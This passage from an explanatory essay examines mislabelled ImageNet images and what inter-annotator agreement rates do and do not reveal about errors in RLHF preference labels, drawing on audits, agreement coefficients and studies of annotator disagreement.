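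"Are we done with ImageNet?" reports that the original labels are right for 90.02% of images, which suggests an error rate of about 10%. But this leaves out 3,163 images for which no label won enough support. If those count as wrong too, the rate is 15.7%, the figure Guo uses for ReaL. Some of those 3,163 original labels may well be right, since crowd workers have good reason to answer "maybe" when they see an unfamiliar lizard.

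The error rates from ReImageNet (11.1%) and ReaL (15.7%) are fairly close, but they largely refer to different images. Guo found that the two recounts agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images. These three figures imply that roughly 6% of labels are wrong by both standards and roughly 20% are wrong by at least one, so fewer than a third of the labels in the larger group are wrong by both.

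Earlier audits also disagreed with one another. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared four of them and found that 57% of the validation images had been checked by more than one. Only 33% of the validation set had identical labels in every audit that checked it. This is a strict test, because two audits can both accept the original label but differ about what else is in the picture. Where the audits agreed, the original label was right for nearly 94% of the images. These are probably the easier pictures, so their error rate of about 6% is a poor estimate for the whole set.

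### Categories without clear boundaries

Some of these disputes can't be settled until someone decides what the category means. Kisel and colleagues give the example of "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as "a cat having a striped coat". Most tabby cats are also striped, but the contest has a separate category for them. In everyday English, a tiger cat is often a small wild cat from Central or South America, and the "tiger cat" images include some of these. They also include real tigers, which have their own category. When Kisel and colleagues ran a classifier on the training images labelled "tiger cat", it classified 57% as tabbies, 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats.

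The tiger labels are obviously wrong, but it is hard to say what a correct label would be for the tabbies. The same goes for "laptop" and "notebook", which are separate categories even though people now use the words interchangeably.

For other categories, the error rate can be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on the definition. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires with sunlight. ImageNet showed its workers this definition, but the category filled up with pictures of sunglasses, which also have their own category. Practically all of these labels are wrong by WordNet's definition but right by what the category has come to mean. Likewise, every picture labelled "canoe" in the validation set shows a kayak.

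When a category's name or definition didn't match its pictures, Volkov and colleagues generally changed the wording to fit the pictures. For example, "ear, spike, capitulum" is supposed to mean a spike of grain, but almost all of its pictures show corn, so they defined it as corn. Their 12% error rate is the rate after these changes, so someone who kept strictly to WordNet's definitions would have found more errors.

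### What experts notice

Russakovsky and colleagues accepted that workers would confuse similar categories, such as bird species, because experts would have cost too much at this scale. They considered this confusion the main source of the remaining errors. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) measured the error rate for wild animals, which make up 27% of the contest's categories. With ecologists' help, they checked all 13,450 validation images in these categories and found that 12% had the wrong label. In some categories, more than 90% did. The mislabelled wild animal images number about 1,600, or 3.2% of the whole validation set, which alone is ten times the error rate the creators found for all categories together.

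Collecting more votes would have helped little here. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier research in which one expert's label for such fine distinctions was better than the average of ten crowd labels. Snow and colleagues had found that four crowd workers could match an expert, but their task was to rate the emotions in headlines, which most people can do. Adding workers doesn't help if none of them can tell a sidewinder from a Saharan horned viper. ImageNet had mislabelled a photograph of one of these snakes, and ReImageNet's annotators settled which it was by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

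In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) also used outside information to review a very accurate classifier's apparent mistakes. They examined all 676 on a part of the validation set that experts had already relabelled to allow several correct answers. Five reviewers studied the pictures, searched the web and discussed every new case on which they did not all agree. The classifier had called one ordinary-looking yellow car a taxi. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city and found that taxis there looked just like the car.

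The five reviewers decided that 298 of the 676 disputed pictures, or 44%, were not clear mistakes. Either the classifier was right, the case was unclear, or there was a problem with the label. The 44% applies only to the disputed pictures, not to ImageNet as a whole. Vasudevan and colleagues report that in a fair number of cases, one reviewer noticed something the other four had missed, and this changed the result. In a simple majority vote, the other four would have outvoted that reviewer.

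### Which of these errors preference labels could inherit

ImageNet labels are wrong for at least four reasons: annotators were careless, they lacked expertise, the categories were badly defined, or the question didn't show the alternative labels. Some of these problems could affect preference labels more easily than others.

Annotators sometimes click on the wrong answer, whether they are labelling images or comparing AI outputs. ImageNet's voting removed most of these slips, but not all. Tsipras and colleagues found 150 images out of 10,000 for which none of their workers accepted the recorded label, and they think most of these were plain labelling mistakes. Most preference labels come from a single person, so there is no vote to remove slips. The error rate from carelessness alone could therefore easily be higher in preference labels than in ImageNet's finished labels.

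Human feedback can also suffer from bad definitions, because the instructions to annotators play the role that WordNet's definitions played for ImageNet. If the instructions don't say whether a short, correct answer is better than a thorough one with a small mistake, two careful people may choose differently, and an auditor who reads the instructions one way will record an error for whoever read them the other way. ImageNet's auditors could at least adjust a category's definition to fit its pictures, but if somebody redefines "better" to fit the choices that annotators made, hardly any choice can count as a mistake.

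Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem of hidden alternatives, because the annotator sees both options and can't approve both, whereas ImageNet's workers approved several breeds for one dog. The finding that another label does at least as well for nearly 40% of images therefore doesn't apply to comparisons. If anything, the second experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, in which workers chose between labels side by side, supports using them. The problem could return if annotators see and score one output at a time, since a confident answer may look fine until a better one appears next to it.

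Comparisons also hide whether either answer is good. ImageNet workers could reject a picture, and they rejected most of the search results, but an annotator who has to choose the better of two bad answers produces the same record as one who chooses between two good ones. If both answers give the wrong dose of a medicine, the label can correctly identify the better one and still favour a dangerous answer.

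These differences make it hard to predict the error rate of preference labels from ImageNet's 12%. Some of that 12% comes from a question that annotators don't have to answer in pairwise comparisons, and ReImageNet's counts don't show how much. The 12% also applies to labels that had already passed a vote, so it isn't the rate at which individual workers made mistakes.

Lack of expertise is the cause of error most likely to carry over from ImageNet to preference labels, where it may do more damage. Workers who knew nothing about terriers could still get the breed right, because the label came from a search engine and often, indirectly, from someone who knew the dog. An annotator comparing two answers about contract law has no such label to start from, and needs to know the law or look it up.

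## What agreement between annotators measures

Auditors can check an ImageNet label by looking at the photograph again and consulting a source such as a website about snakes. For preference labels, researchers usually report inter-annotator agreement instead, which is how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. When the choice is between two outputs, most published rates fall between 60% and 80%. Agreement of 73% could come from annotators who are each independently wrong 16% of the time, or from annotators who make no mistakes but prefer different outputs, so it can't be read as a 27% error rate.

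### Raw agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. In the notation of *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026), it is

$$p_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(y_i^{(1)} = y_i^{(2)}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are the two annotators' labels for item $i$, and the symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With more than two annotators, researchers can average over all pairs of people. Four people form six pairs, so a vote of 3 to 1 counts as 50% agreement (three matching pairs out of six) and a vote of 2 to 2 as 33%.

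Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two people who guess at random agree half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. In an early RLHF project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators picked the best of four texts, and the researchers themselves agreed on only about 60% of the items. That is lower than 73% on a two-way choice, but guessing would produce 25% agreement instead of 50%.

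Cohen's kappa puts such figures on a common scale:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the annotators beat chance, and the denominator is how far they could have beaten it. Guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. For 73% agreement on a two-way choice in which both options win equally often,

$$\kappa = \frac{0.73 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.46$$

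The researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time when choosing among four options. Corrected for chance, that is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.47, which is practically the same. They agreed with the hired annotators much less often, 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, or about 0.17 and 0.28 after the correction.

Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the others. Kappa therefore estimates it from how often each annotator uses each label, which *EmbodiSafety* (2026) calls the "marginal label frequencies". The two large recounts of ImageNet agree on 86% of the images. One accepts about 89% of the recorded labels and the other about 84%, so they would agree on 76.7% of the images even if each had chosen which labels to reject at random. Kappa is then (0.860 − 0.767)/(1 − 0.767), or only 0.40.

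Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, it sets $p_e$ to $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of one label. This is one half when the labels are balanced and falls towards zero as one label becomes nearly universal, whereas kappa's estimate rises towards one. The rationale is that annotators have little need to guess when nearly every item clearly belongs in the same category. For the ImageNet recounts, AC1 is 0.82, about twice the kappa from the same data.

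Researchers who report several coefficients find similar gaps. In *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026), two researchers labelled 100 Reddit posts for 13 features. Raw agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.95, AC1 from 0.64 to 0.94, and kappa from 0.37 to 0.60. A score of 0.60 was therefore the highest kappa for any feature, but would have been the lowest score on either of the other two measures.

This is less of a problem for a plain choice between two outputs, because their order is arbitrary. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators scored pairs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the average score was −0.003. With labels this balanced, kappa and AC1 both reduce to twice the raw agreement minus one.

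Agreement statistics for scales like this one also need to account for the size of each disagreement, because "slightly better" and "much better" are closer to each other than either is to "much worse". Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. On the 0-to-4 scale of *HelpSteer2*, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) explains that AC2, the weighted version of AC1, also counts larger disagreements more heavily.

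Weighted coefficients can't be converted into the share of pairs on which two people chose the same output, because they weight disagreements by distance on the rating scale. On a five-point scale from "A is clearly better" through a tie to "B is clearly better", "slightly A" and "slightly B" are two steps apart, and so are "clearly A" and a tie. The annotators contradict each other only in the first case.

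### Agreement rates for preference labels

The figures in the next table come from different kinds of comparison. The oldest is from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where annotators compared two summaries of the same Reddit post. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model, gives a figure for the annotators who compared the finished model with its competitors. *HREF* (2024) and *RMB* (2024) are test collections for automatic judges and reward models, and *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares two groups of annotators. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by a language model.

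| Source | Who is compared with whom | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators with researchers | Left out | 77% ± 2 |
| | Researchers with each other | Left out | 73% ± 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Annotators who supplied training data, with each other | Unclear | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| | A separate group of annotators, with each other | Unclear | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
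| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Anthropic's researchers with crowd workers | None in the data | About 63% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | Trained experts with annotators from the general public | Counted | 70% |
| *HREF* | Each of four annotators with the others | Unclear | 67.0% |
| *RMB* | Students with each other, on helpfulness | Unclear | 70% |
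| | Students with each other, on harmlessness | Unclear | 86% |
| *Llama 2* | Three annotators per comparison, with each other | Counted | AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Zhang and colleagues, on MultiPref | Four annotators per pair, with each other | Counted | Weighted kappa of 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, on HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators per pair, with each other | Counted (equal scores) | Weighted kappa of 0.389 |
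| Wang and colleagues | The three annotators per pair who agreed most | Not offered | Weighted kappa of 0.890 |
| Baig and colleagues | One researcher with other researchers | Left out | 77% |

On a balanced two-way choice without ties, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26 and 77% to 0.54. The 63% figure comes from about 320 comparisons, so sample size alone gives it a margin of error of about five points either way. Anthropic's researchers also suspected that they had drawn a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

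Researchers' judgments are not obviously a better standard than those of hired annotators. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with the annotators slightly more often than with one another, though the margins of error overlap. Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Their judgments were no longer independent after discussion, so the 95% is little evidence of how often they would have agreed separately.

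Agreement also depends on the wording of the question. The students in *RMB* agreed much more often about which answer was less harmful than about which was more helpful. In *HREF*, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

### What ties and filtering do to the figure

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, two groups of annotators judged the same 209 pairs of outputs and could call a tie. They gave the same answer for 70% of the pairs and picked opposite winners for 4.5%. For the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

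When the researchers considered only judgments that named a winner, agreement rose to 77% and opposite choices to 6.5%. These figures don't add up to 100%, presumably because the other group still called some of these pairs a tie. If so, dropping every pair that either group called a tie, as the summarisation project does, would leave 77 matching choices for every 6.5 opposite ones, or 92% agreement. The same answers therefore give 70%, 77% or 92% agreement, depending on how ties are treated.

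Ties are common in other datasets too. In MultiPref, they make up about 26% of individual judgments, according to *ResponseRank*.

Filtering has an even larger effect. *HelpSteer2* reports an initial weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness scores. Kappa rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and kept only the three scores per response that were closest together. Dropping the samples whose remaining scores were still too far apart, about 10% of the total, raised it to 0.791. Overall, the team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations. Clearer guidelines may well have improved the judgments, but the published figures don't separate this from the effect of removing disagreement.

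Keeping only the closest three labels can produce agreement even when the labels are random. If five people each toss a coin, at least three coins must show the same side, so anyone who keeps three matching results and discards the other two will report perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on Wang and colleagues' six-step scale, but they kept the three closest judgments and then also removed pairs on which these differed by more than two points. They partly credit this filtering for their kappa of 0.890, along with careful recruitment and quality control.

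Zhang and colleagues got 0.389 for HelpSteer2 because they used the annotations from before the filtering. They also measured agreement on the difference between two responses' scores, which combines the noise in both. Their counts show differences that a single coefficient can hide. Not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the winner in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. But strong preferences in opposite directions were more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%).

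The 77% for experts in TASTE also comes from a selected set of pairs. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of the others only 53% of the time, close to chance. The rate was 68% for preferences about which a researcher was still strongly confident after the discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a researcher with that confidence had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

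Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew one score for each from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion, and checked which was higher. They could do this for 85 of the 92 pairs, after leaving out ties, and the higher score matched the original preference 77% of the time. They think this is slightly too low, because two people may use the scale differently. When one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but on only 50 pairs. Neither number measures how often safety researchers agree about research proposals in general.

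### Three explanations for 73%

Suppose annotators must choose between two outputs without ties, the data are unfiltered, and two randomly chosen annotators agree 73% of the time. At least three quite different situations could produce this rate.

Everyone may make occasional slips. If each person picks the wrong output with probability $e$, independently of the others, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

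$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

With $e$ at 0.16, this is 0.73. Each output has a correct ranking, and 16% of the individual labels get it wrong.

Alternatively, some pairs may be obvious and others toss-ups. If everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and chooses at random on the other 54%, agreement is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5, which is again 0.73. Under this explanation, the share of obvious pairs always equals kappa when choices are balanced. If the toss-ups really are equally good, nobody has made a mistake. If one output is better but annotators can't tell, they are wrong on half of the toss-ups, and 27% of all labels are errors.

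Finally, annotators may have different preferences. If 84% always prefer the shorter answer and 16% always prefer the longer one, two randomly chosen annotators agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 0.73. Each annotator reports their own preference perfectly, so none of them makes an error unless the instructions were to prefer shorter answers.

The same agreement rate can therefore occur with an error rate of 0%, 16% or 27%. The error rate can be higher still, because people also agree when they make the same mistake. If annotators all choose wrongly on half of the pairs that seem obvious, the error rate in the toss-up example rises from 27% to 50% and agreement remains at 73%.

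### What would tell them apart

Collecting more votes on each pair shows whether disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated on certain pairs, and asking the same person again shows whether their choice is stable. The table lists each explanation's predictions, assuming that slips and random choices are independent each time and that the voters are a random sample of annotators.

| Observation | Everyone slips 16% of the time | 54% of pairs are toss-ups | 16% want the opposite |
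|---|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Three people all agree | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Four people split 2 to 2 | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| Ten people all agree | 17% | 46% | 17% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 73% | 73% | 100% |

Three votes per pair are no better than two for detecting toss-ups. Three people choosing between two outputs either all agree or split 2 to 1, and the average agreement between two people already determines how often each happens. A fourth vote distinguishes an even split from a single dissenter. With ten votes, the toss-ups are easy to see, because nearly half of the pairs are unanimous and most of the others are close to 5 to 5.

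Collecting more votes from different people can't show whether the dissenting votes are slips or the views of a stable minority, because in both cases about 84% of the votes on every pair go to the same output. Asking the same person again can show the difference, provided that the person doesn't just remember the earlier answer. But a stable choice isn't necessarily a correct one, since someone who has misunderstood the instructions may give the same wrong answer every time.

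If the same people are always in the minority, their records can also identify them, because they agree with each other and disagree with everyone else. This requires annotators to have judged many of the same items. *HelpSteer2* used about 1,000 annotators and reports that individual annotators rarely had sets of samples in common.

The summarisation project offers a rough test. On a subset of comparisons with enough votes, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators did so 77% of the time. Assuming the researchers behaved like annotators, voting would not have helped if every disagreement came from a toss-up, because the majority of three coin tosses is as random as one toss. The majority should have reached about 78% if everyone made mistakes equally often on every pair, or if a stable minority as large as that error rate disagreed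 with the rest.

The observed increase is therefore evidence against pure toss-ups. The project's other figures are evidence against a single error rate for every pair, since agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Annotators probably make more slips on some pairs than on others and also have real differences in taste.

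Ratings of single responses also point to individual variation. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five people per response. Each person's agreement with the average of the others was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.320. Alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. A language model's ratings agreed better with the human average, at 0.583. The average was therefore fairly predictable even though individual workers often departed from it. This would happen if workers were careless in different ways or had different standards, and alpha can't distinguish between these explanations.

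### Agreement falls when the outputs are close

How often annotators agree depends heavily on what they compare. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) had people rank pictures that different image generators had made from the same description. In the test set of 400 descriptions, ten people ranked each group of nine or ten pictures, which amounts to 153,000 pairwise choices.

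Annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when they compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with its predecessor, version 1.4. The lowest rate was 61.6%, for the generators FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP. Wu and colleagues plotted agreement against the difference in quality, which they estimated with their own scoring model, and found that agreement was lower for generators of similar quality.

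These rates come from the same pool of annotators, working with the same instructions and descriptions. If slips explained all the disagreement, the annotators would have an error rate of 26% when comparing FuseDream with VQGAN+CLIP and under 4% when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE.

The Bradley-Terry model, which links reward scores to choices, predicts that people agree more often when the two outputs' scores are further apart. If $p$ is the probability that a person prefers the higher-scored output, two people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is 50% when the scores are equal, 61% when they differ by 1, 79% when they differ by 2 and 91% when they differ by 3. A dataset's agreement rate therefore depends on the mix of close and lopsided pairs its creators chose.

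Annotators also agree more about text when the responses differ more clearly in quality. In *Llama 2*, agreement between annotators (AC2) was near the bottom of its range when they compared Meta's largest model with ChatGPT, because the two won about equally often. It was near the top when they compared a smaller Meta model with Falcon, which was clearly weaker. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choices 80.7% of the time when they had called one response "significantly better", but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. In TASTE, agreement on pairs from the same prompt rose from 68% to 83% when Baig and colleagues required the scores to differ by at least two points.

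*HREF* gives evidence that low agreement does not just mean careless annotators. Its annotators had to judge at least nine out of ten easy pairs correctly to qualify, so they could do the task when the difference was clear. They then agreed only 67% of the time on the actual pairs.

The rates in the first table therefore can't be used to rank annotators or datasets. Annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time in the summarisation project and 63% of the time in Anthropic's. Anthropic's crowd workers may have been worse at the job, since the summarisation annotators had training and regular feedback, but the tasks also differed. The 77% covers short summaries from one particular model, while Anthropic's workers compared replies in open-ended conversations, and both replies often came from the same model or closely related ones.

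In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured how similar the wording of paired responses was, using a program that represents each text as a list of numbers. They found many more similar pairs in Anthropic's dataset than in UltraFeedback, another popular dataset. Responses with similar wording can still differ in quality, because changing one digit can ruin an answer. But the difference between the datasets is a reason to expect more pairs that are hard to rank in Anthropic's data, however good the annotators were.

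Agreement may even fall because the models have improved. Anthropic's researchers collected comparisons from three successive sets of models, each better than the last. Their final reward model correctly predicted 74% of the workers' choices on the earliest set, 70% on the next and 67% on the latest. They concluded that high-quality responses are harder to tell apart. If this is true for people too, agreement could decline from year to year even among the same annotators working just as carefully.

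Comparing two groups of annotators fairly requires both to judge the same pairs. The summarisation project used a similar idea to watch for changes over time. Most batches included comparisons between a human-written summary and one from an early model, and the researchers tracked how often annotators preferred each. Because the kind of comparison stayed the same, a shift in these preferences would have suggested that the annotators had changed.

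### Why ImageNet's accuracy is a different quantity

The 99.7% reported for ImageNet is its precision, the share of accepted images whose label is right according to a later check. Unlike an agreement rate, it compares labels with the answer from that check instead of with another person's label, applies to the result of several votes, and excludes the images that voters rejected.

The two quantities can differ widely. Suppose workers who check search results are wrong 16% of the time, independently of one another, so two of them agree on 73% of the pictures. Suppose also that 10% of the pictures match the category, which is about what ImageNet's makers found. The project accepts a picture only if everyone who sees it says yes.

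| Yes votes required | Accepted pictures that are right | Matching pictures that are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 2 | 75% | 71% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 42% |

The workers in every row are equally good and agree equally often, but precision rises from 37% to 99.8% because the project collects more votes and discards more than half of the good pictures. ImageNet's actual workers did better than these hypothetical ones on easy categories, since a single yes vote made it 85% probable that a picture showed a cat.

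A fairer comparison would be between preference labels and ImageNet's individual votes. In the ImageNet creators' Burmese cat example, six workers voted on three photographs, which got six, four and three yes votes. Of the 45 possible pairs of votes on the same photograph, 28 match. That is 62% agreement, about the same as between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers. The creators chose these photographs to show that workers can disagree, so 62% is not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole. But the example does show that a dataset with a reported precision of 99.7% can contain categories in which individual votes look as unreliable as preference labels.

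There is no simple way to compute a comparable precision for preference labels, because that requires a standard to check them against. When the summarisation researchers served as the standard, they agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Among the preference figures, Wang and colleagues' 0.890 is probably the most like ImageNet's 99.7%, because it too describes what remained after several people had voted and the disputed cases had been removed, but it still measures only whether the remaining annotators agree. ImageNet could also replace a disputed picture of a cat with a clearer one, whereas a model may need guidance on the very pairs of answers that annotators dispute.

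## Whether a preference judgment has a correct answer

A label can be wrong only if another label would have been right. A photographed terrier has a breed even if none of the annotators knows it. Whether one chatbot answer is better than another depends on what the user asked, and preference datasets mix questions that differ in this respect:

| What settles the question | Example | When a label is wrong |
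|---|---|---|
| A fact that anyone can check | A user asks, in jumbled spelling, for three times nine minus seven | The annotator picks a wrong sum over an answer of 20 |
| A written guideline | A user asks how to physically discipline a pet; one reply suggests ways and the other says it is unacceptable | The choice goes against the guideline |
| The annotator's own taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | The annotator records something other than what they prefer |
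| Nothing, because the annotator has no view | A user types "Hello" and the model offers to help | Never, because there is no preference to misreport |

An auditor can check the sum by adding it up. The auditor needs the guideline to check the answer to the pet question, and a different guideline could give a different error rate. Only the annotator can say whether the recipe label is right, and no one can say whether the greeting label is right.

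Real pairs often combine several of these. If one answer gets a date right and the other is easier to read, an annotator can check the date in a reference book, but can't look up how much getting it right should count.

### Why annotators prefer opposite answers

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously released only combined labels. They examined divergent pairs, on which annotators chose different winners and at least one had a strong preference. These made up 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

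The researchers read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of causes. Three of them then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
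| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request that can be read in several ways | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, one user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one response, the model introduced itself as a server and described its strengths. In the other, it printed the prompt where a user would type commands. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotation errors, and that things like length, complexity and ambiguous requests influence more than 75% of the disagreements.

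The table supports this conclusion less firmly than it seems. "Mistakes in a response" means that an answer contained an error and the annotators either missed it or gave it different weight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs are divergent and 14% of those fall into this category. In HelpSteer2, both figures are 24%. The category therefore covers between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. This isn't the annotators' error rate, because misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button leaves no trace in the text. Zhang and colleagues collected no new judgments, so they had to infer the causes of disagreement. Almost any two answers differ in length, so someone looking for a reason why one annotator in four dissented can usually find one.

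Careless mistakes alone could also produce this many split votes. If four annotators each chose the wrong response 12% of the time, independently and without ties, about 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenter. The smaller group of pairs for which annotators strongly preferred opposite responses is better evidence of differences in taste. Annotators can also choose "significantly better" by mistake, but carelessness is a less plausible explanation for two strong and opposite verdicts.

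Standard reward models do not distinguish disputed preferences from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on majority preferences and measured its average confidence in the response it scored higher. On MultiPref, this was 0.79 for pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, 0.80 for divergent pairs, and 0.82 for pairs with strong preferences in both directions. A language model trained against these scores would be rewarded about as much for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

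### Answers without a preference behind them

Disagreements can come from taste only if the people who disagree know what they prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether they do in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. They argue that researchers have worked hard on how to combine preferences without first checking that annotators' answers are preferences.

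Their argument draws on some sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost unrelated. He concluded that they had no opinion and answered anyway. Later experiments showed that people choose differently when they hear of a "90% survival rate" than when they hear of a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same. On this basis, Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

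- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but has to answer to complete the task.
- A constructed preference is one that the person works out on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may come out differently next time.
- A measurement artifact results from a fault in the measurement, for example when an annotator misunderstands the scale or when people take "helpful" to mean different things.
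- A genuine preference stays much the same when someone repeats or rewords the question.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling them apart by asking the same person again, in the same or different words. They acknowledge that this can't reveal every problem. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent, as will a colleague who always reads it as "emotionally supportive". The two may disagree about many pairs even though they have the same values.

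### Scores for identical replies

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for inconsistency in PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how 1,500 crowd workers from many countries rated the replies. The workers received no guidelines on what makes a reply good, so that their ratings would reflect their own views.

The researchers searched PRISM for cases in which one person had scored replies to two nearly identical prompts. They counted a difference of at least 15 points on the 100-point scale as an inconsistency, and found 136 such cases, or 19.9% of the similar pairs, which implies about 683 pairs in all. The average difference was 34 points.

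But the search matched only the prompts, so the replies could differ. The two replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 cases, and in only 44 of those did they also come from the same model. In the other 71 cases, people gave different scores to different replies, as raters are supposed to do. An appendix gives a much higher rate of inconsistency for a wider pool, about 55% of 43,933 pairs. These pairs were also selected for similar prompts, so many of them presumably contain quite different replies.

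The 44 exact repeats are more informative. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", a friendly offer of help. Another gave both 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache (a hidden container for a treasure-hunting game). A cautious answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from a single annotator. A reply in which the chatbot merely repeated the user's words got 47 and 1, also from a single annotator.

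Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting and the geocache. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, including the Kanye West answer, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. They considered four to be measurement artifacts, such as the score of 47 for an echo. Only one case, about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement, seemed to them to reflect a genuine but unsettled view.

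These percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are in preference data. The 44 cases include only scores that differed by at least 15 points, so they leave out people who scored an identical reply consistently. The cases also aren't independent, because the three scores for "Hello" form three different pairs and presumably account for three of the 44. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that they can't estimate how many consistent responses are non-attitudes.

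They also classified the cases themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They labelled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. The researchers take this strong link as support for their scheme, but under that scheme a classifier should already expect non-attitudes when the content is generic.

The greeting's rating could also be an artifact of the scale. Without guidelines, a person might give "Hi there!" 100 for being a perfectly good greeting, 50 for being unremarkable, or 10 for containing no information. The geocache answer is an even weaker example of a non-attitude. It answers a factual question correctly, so a score of 15 looks more like a mistake than a missing opinion.

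RLHF usually relies on choices between two outputs, and ratings can shift without changing which one a person prefers. Suppose someone scores two answers 80 and 60 in one session, and 60 and 40 in another because they have become stricter. Both scores have moved by 20 points, which exceeds the 15-point threshold for inconsistency, but the person still prefers the first answer. If the scores instead go from 62 and 60 to 58 and 61, both changes are well below the threshold, but the preference has reversed. The PRISM results therefore can't be converted into an error rate for pairwise labels.

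### Harm ratings and the 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a second test on harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible), according to their own values. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs with similar wording. They found seven and judged three of them to be the same request in different words.

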